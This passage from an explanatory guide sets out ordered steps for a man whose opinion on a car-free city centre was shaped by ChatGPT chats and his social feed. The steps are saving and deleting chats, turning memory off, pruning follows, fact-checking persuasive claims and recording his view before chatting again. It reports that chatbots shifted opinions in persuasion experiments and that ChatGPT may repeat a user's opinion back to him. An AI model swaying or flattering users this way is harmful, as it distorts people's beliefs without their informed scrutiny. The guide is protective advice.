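| 6. Write down his view before asking a chatbot again | What he can notice about P | Inference |

None of the experiments combined these steps, so their order is also inference. Saving has to come first because he will need ChatGPT's exact claims for the fifth step. He should keep the copy outside ChatGPT and any app connected to it, or the chatbot may be able to read it again. Deleting comes early because it can take weeks to finish. With memory off in the meantime, ChatGPT is less likely to repeat his opinion back to him.

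He should prune his follows before he resets the feed. Otherwise the campaigners would still be in his new feed on the first evening, and watching them would tune it to his old interests again. If he prunes first, the feed will probably show him less about the subject for a short time after the reset, and he can use that time for the fifth step.

That step is the only one that deals directly with what he now believes. He can use the saved chats to list the claims that persuaded him, such as the claim that closing a city centre to cars cuts shops' takings by a third, and check each one against the council's figures or studies of other cities. This is slow, but answering specific claims has worked better in experiments than a general warning about bias. He should do it before he goes back to the chatbot, because knowing the main facts will help him judge its claims.

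Writing down his view before a chat lets him see whether it has changed, but won't protect him from being persuaded. Participants in the large persuasion experiments rated their opinions before they talked to a chatbot, and it still changed their opinions. If he writes that he is 60 out of 100 against the plan, with his two best reasons, and finds himself at 70 after a ten-minute chat, he can look back through the conversation for the claim that shifted his view and check that one too.
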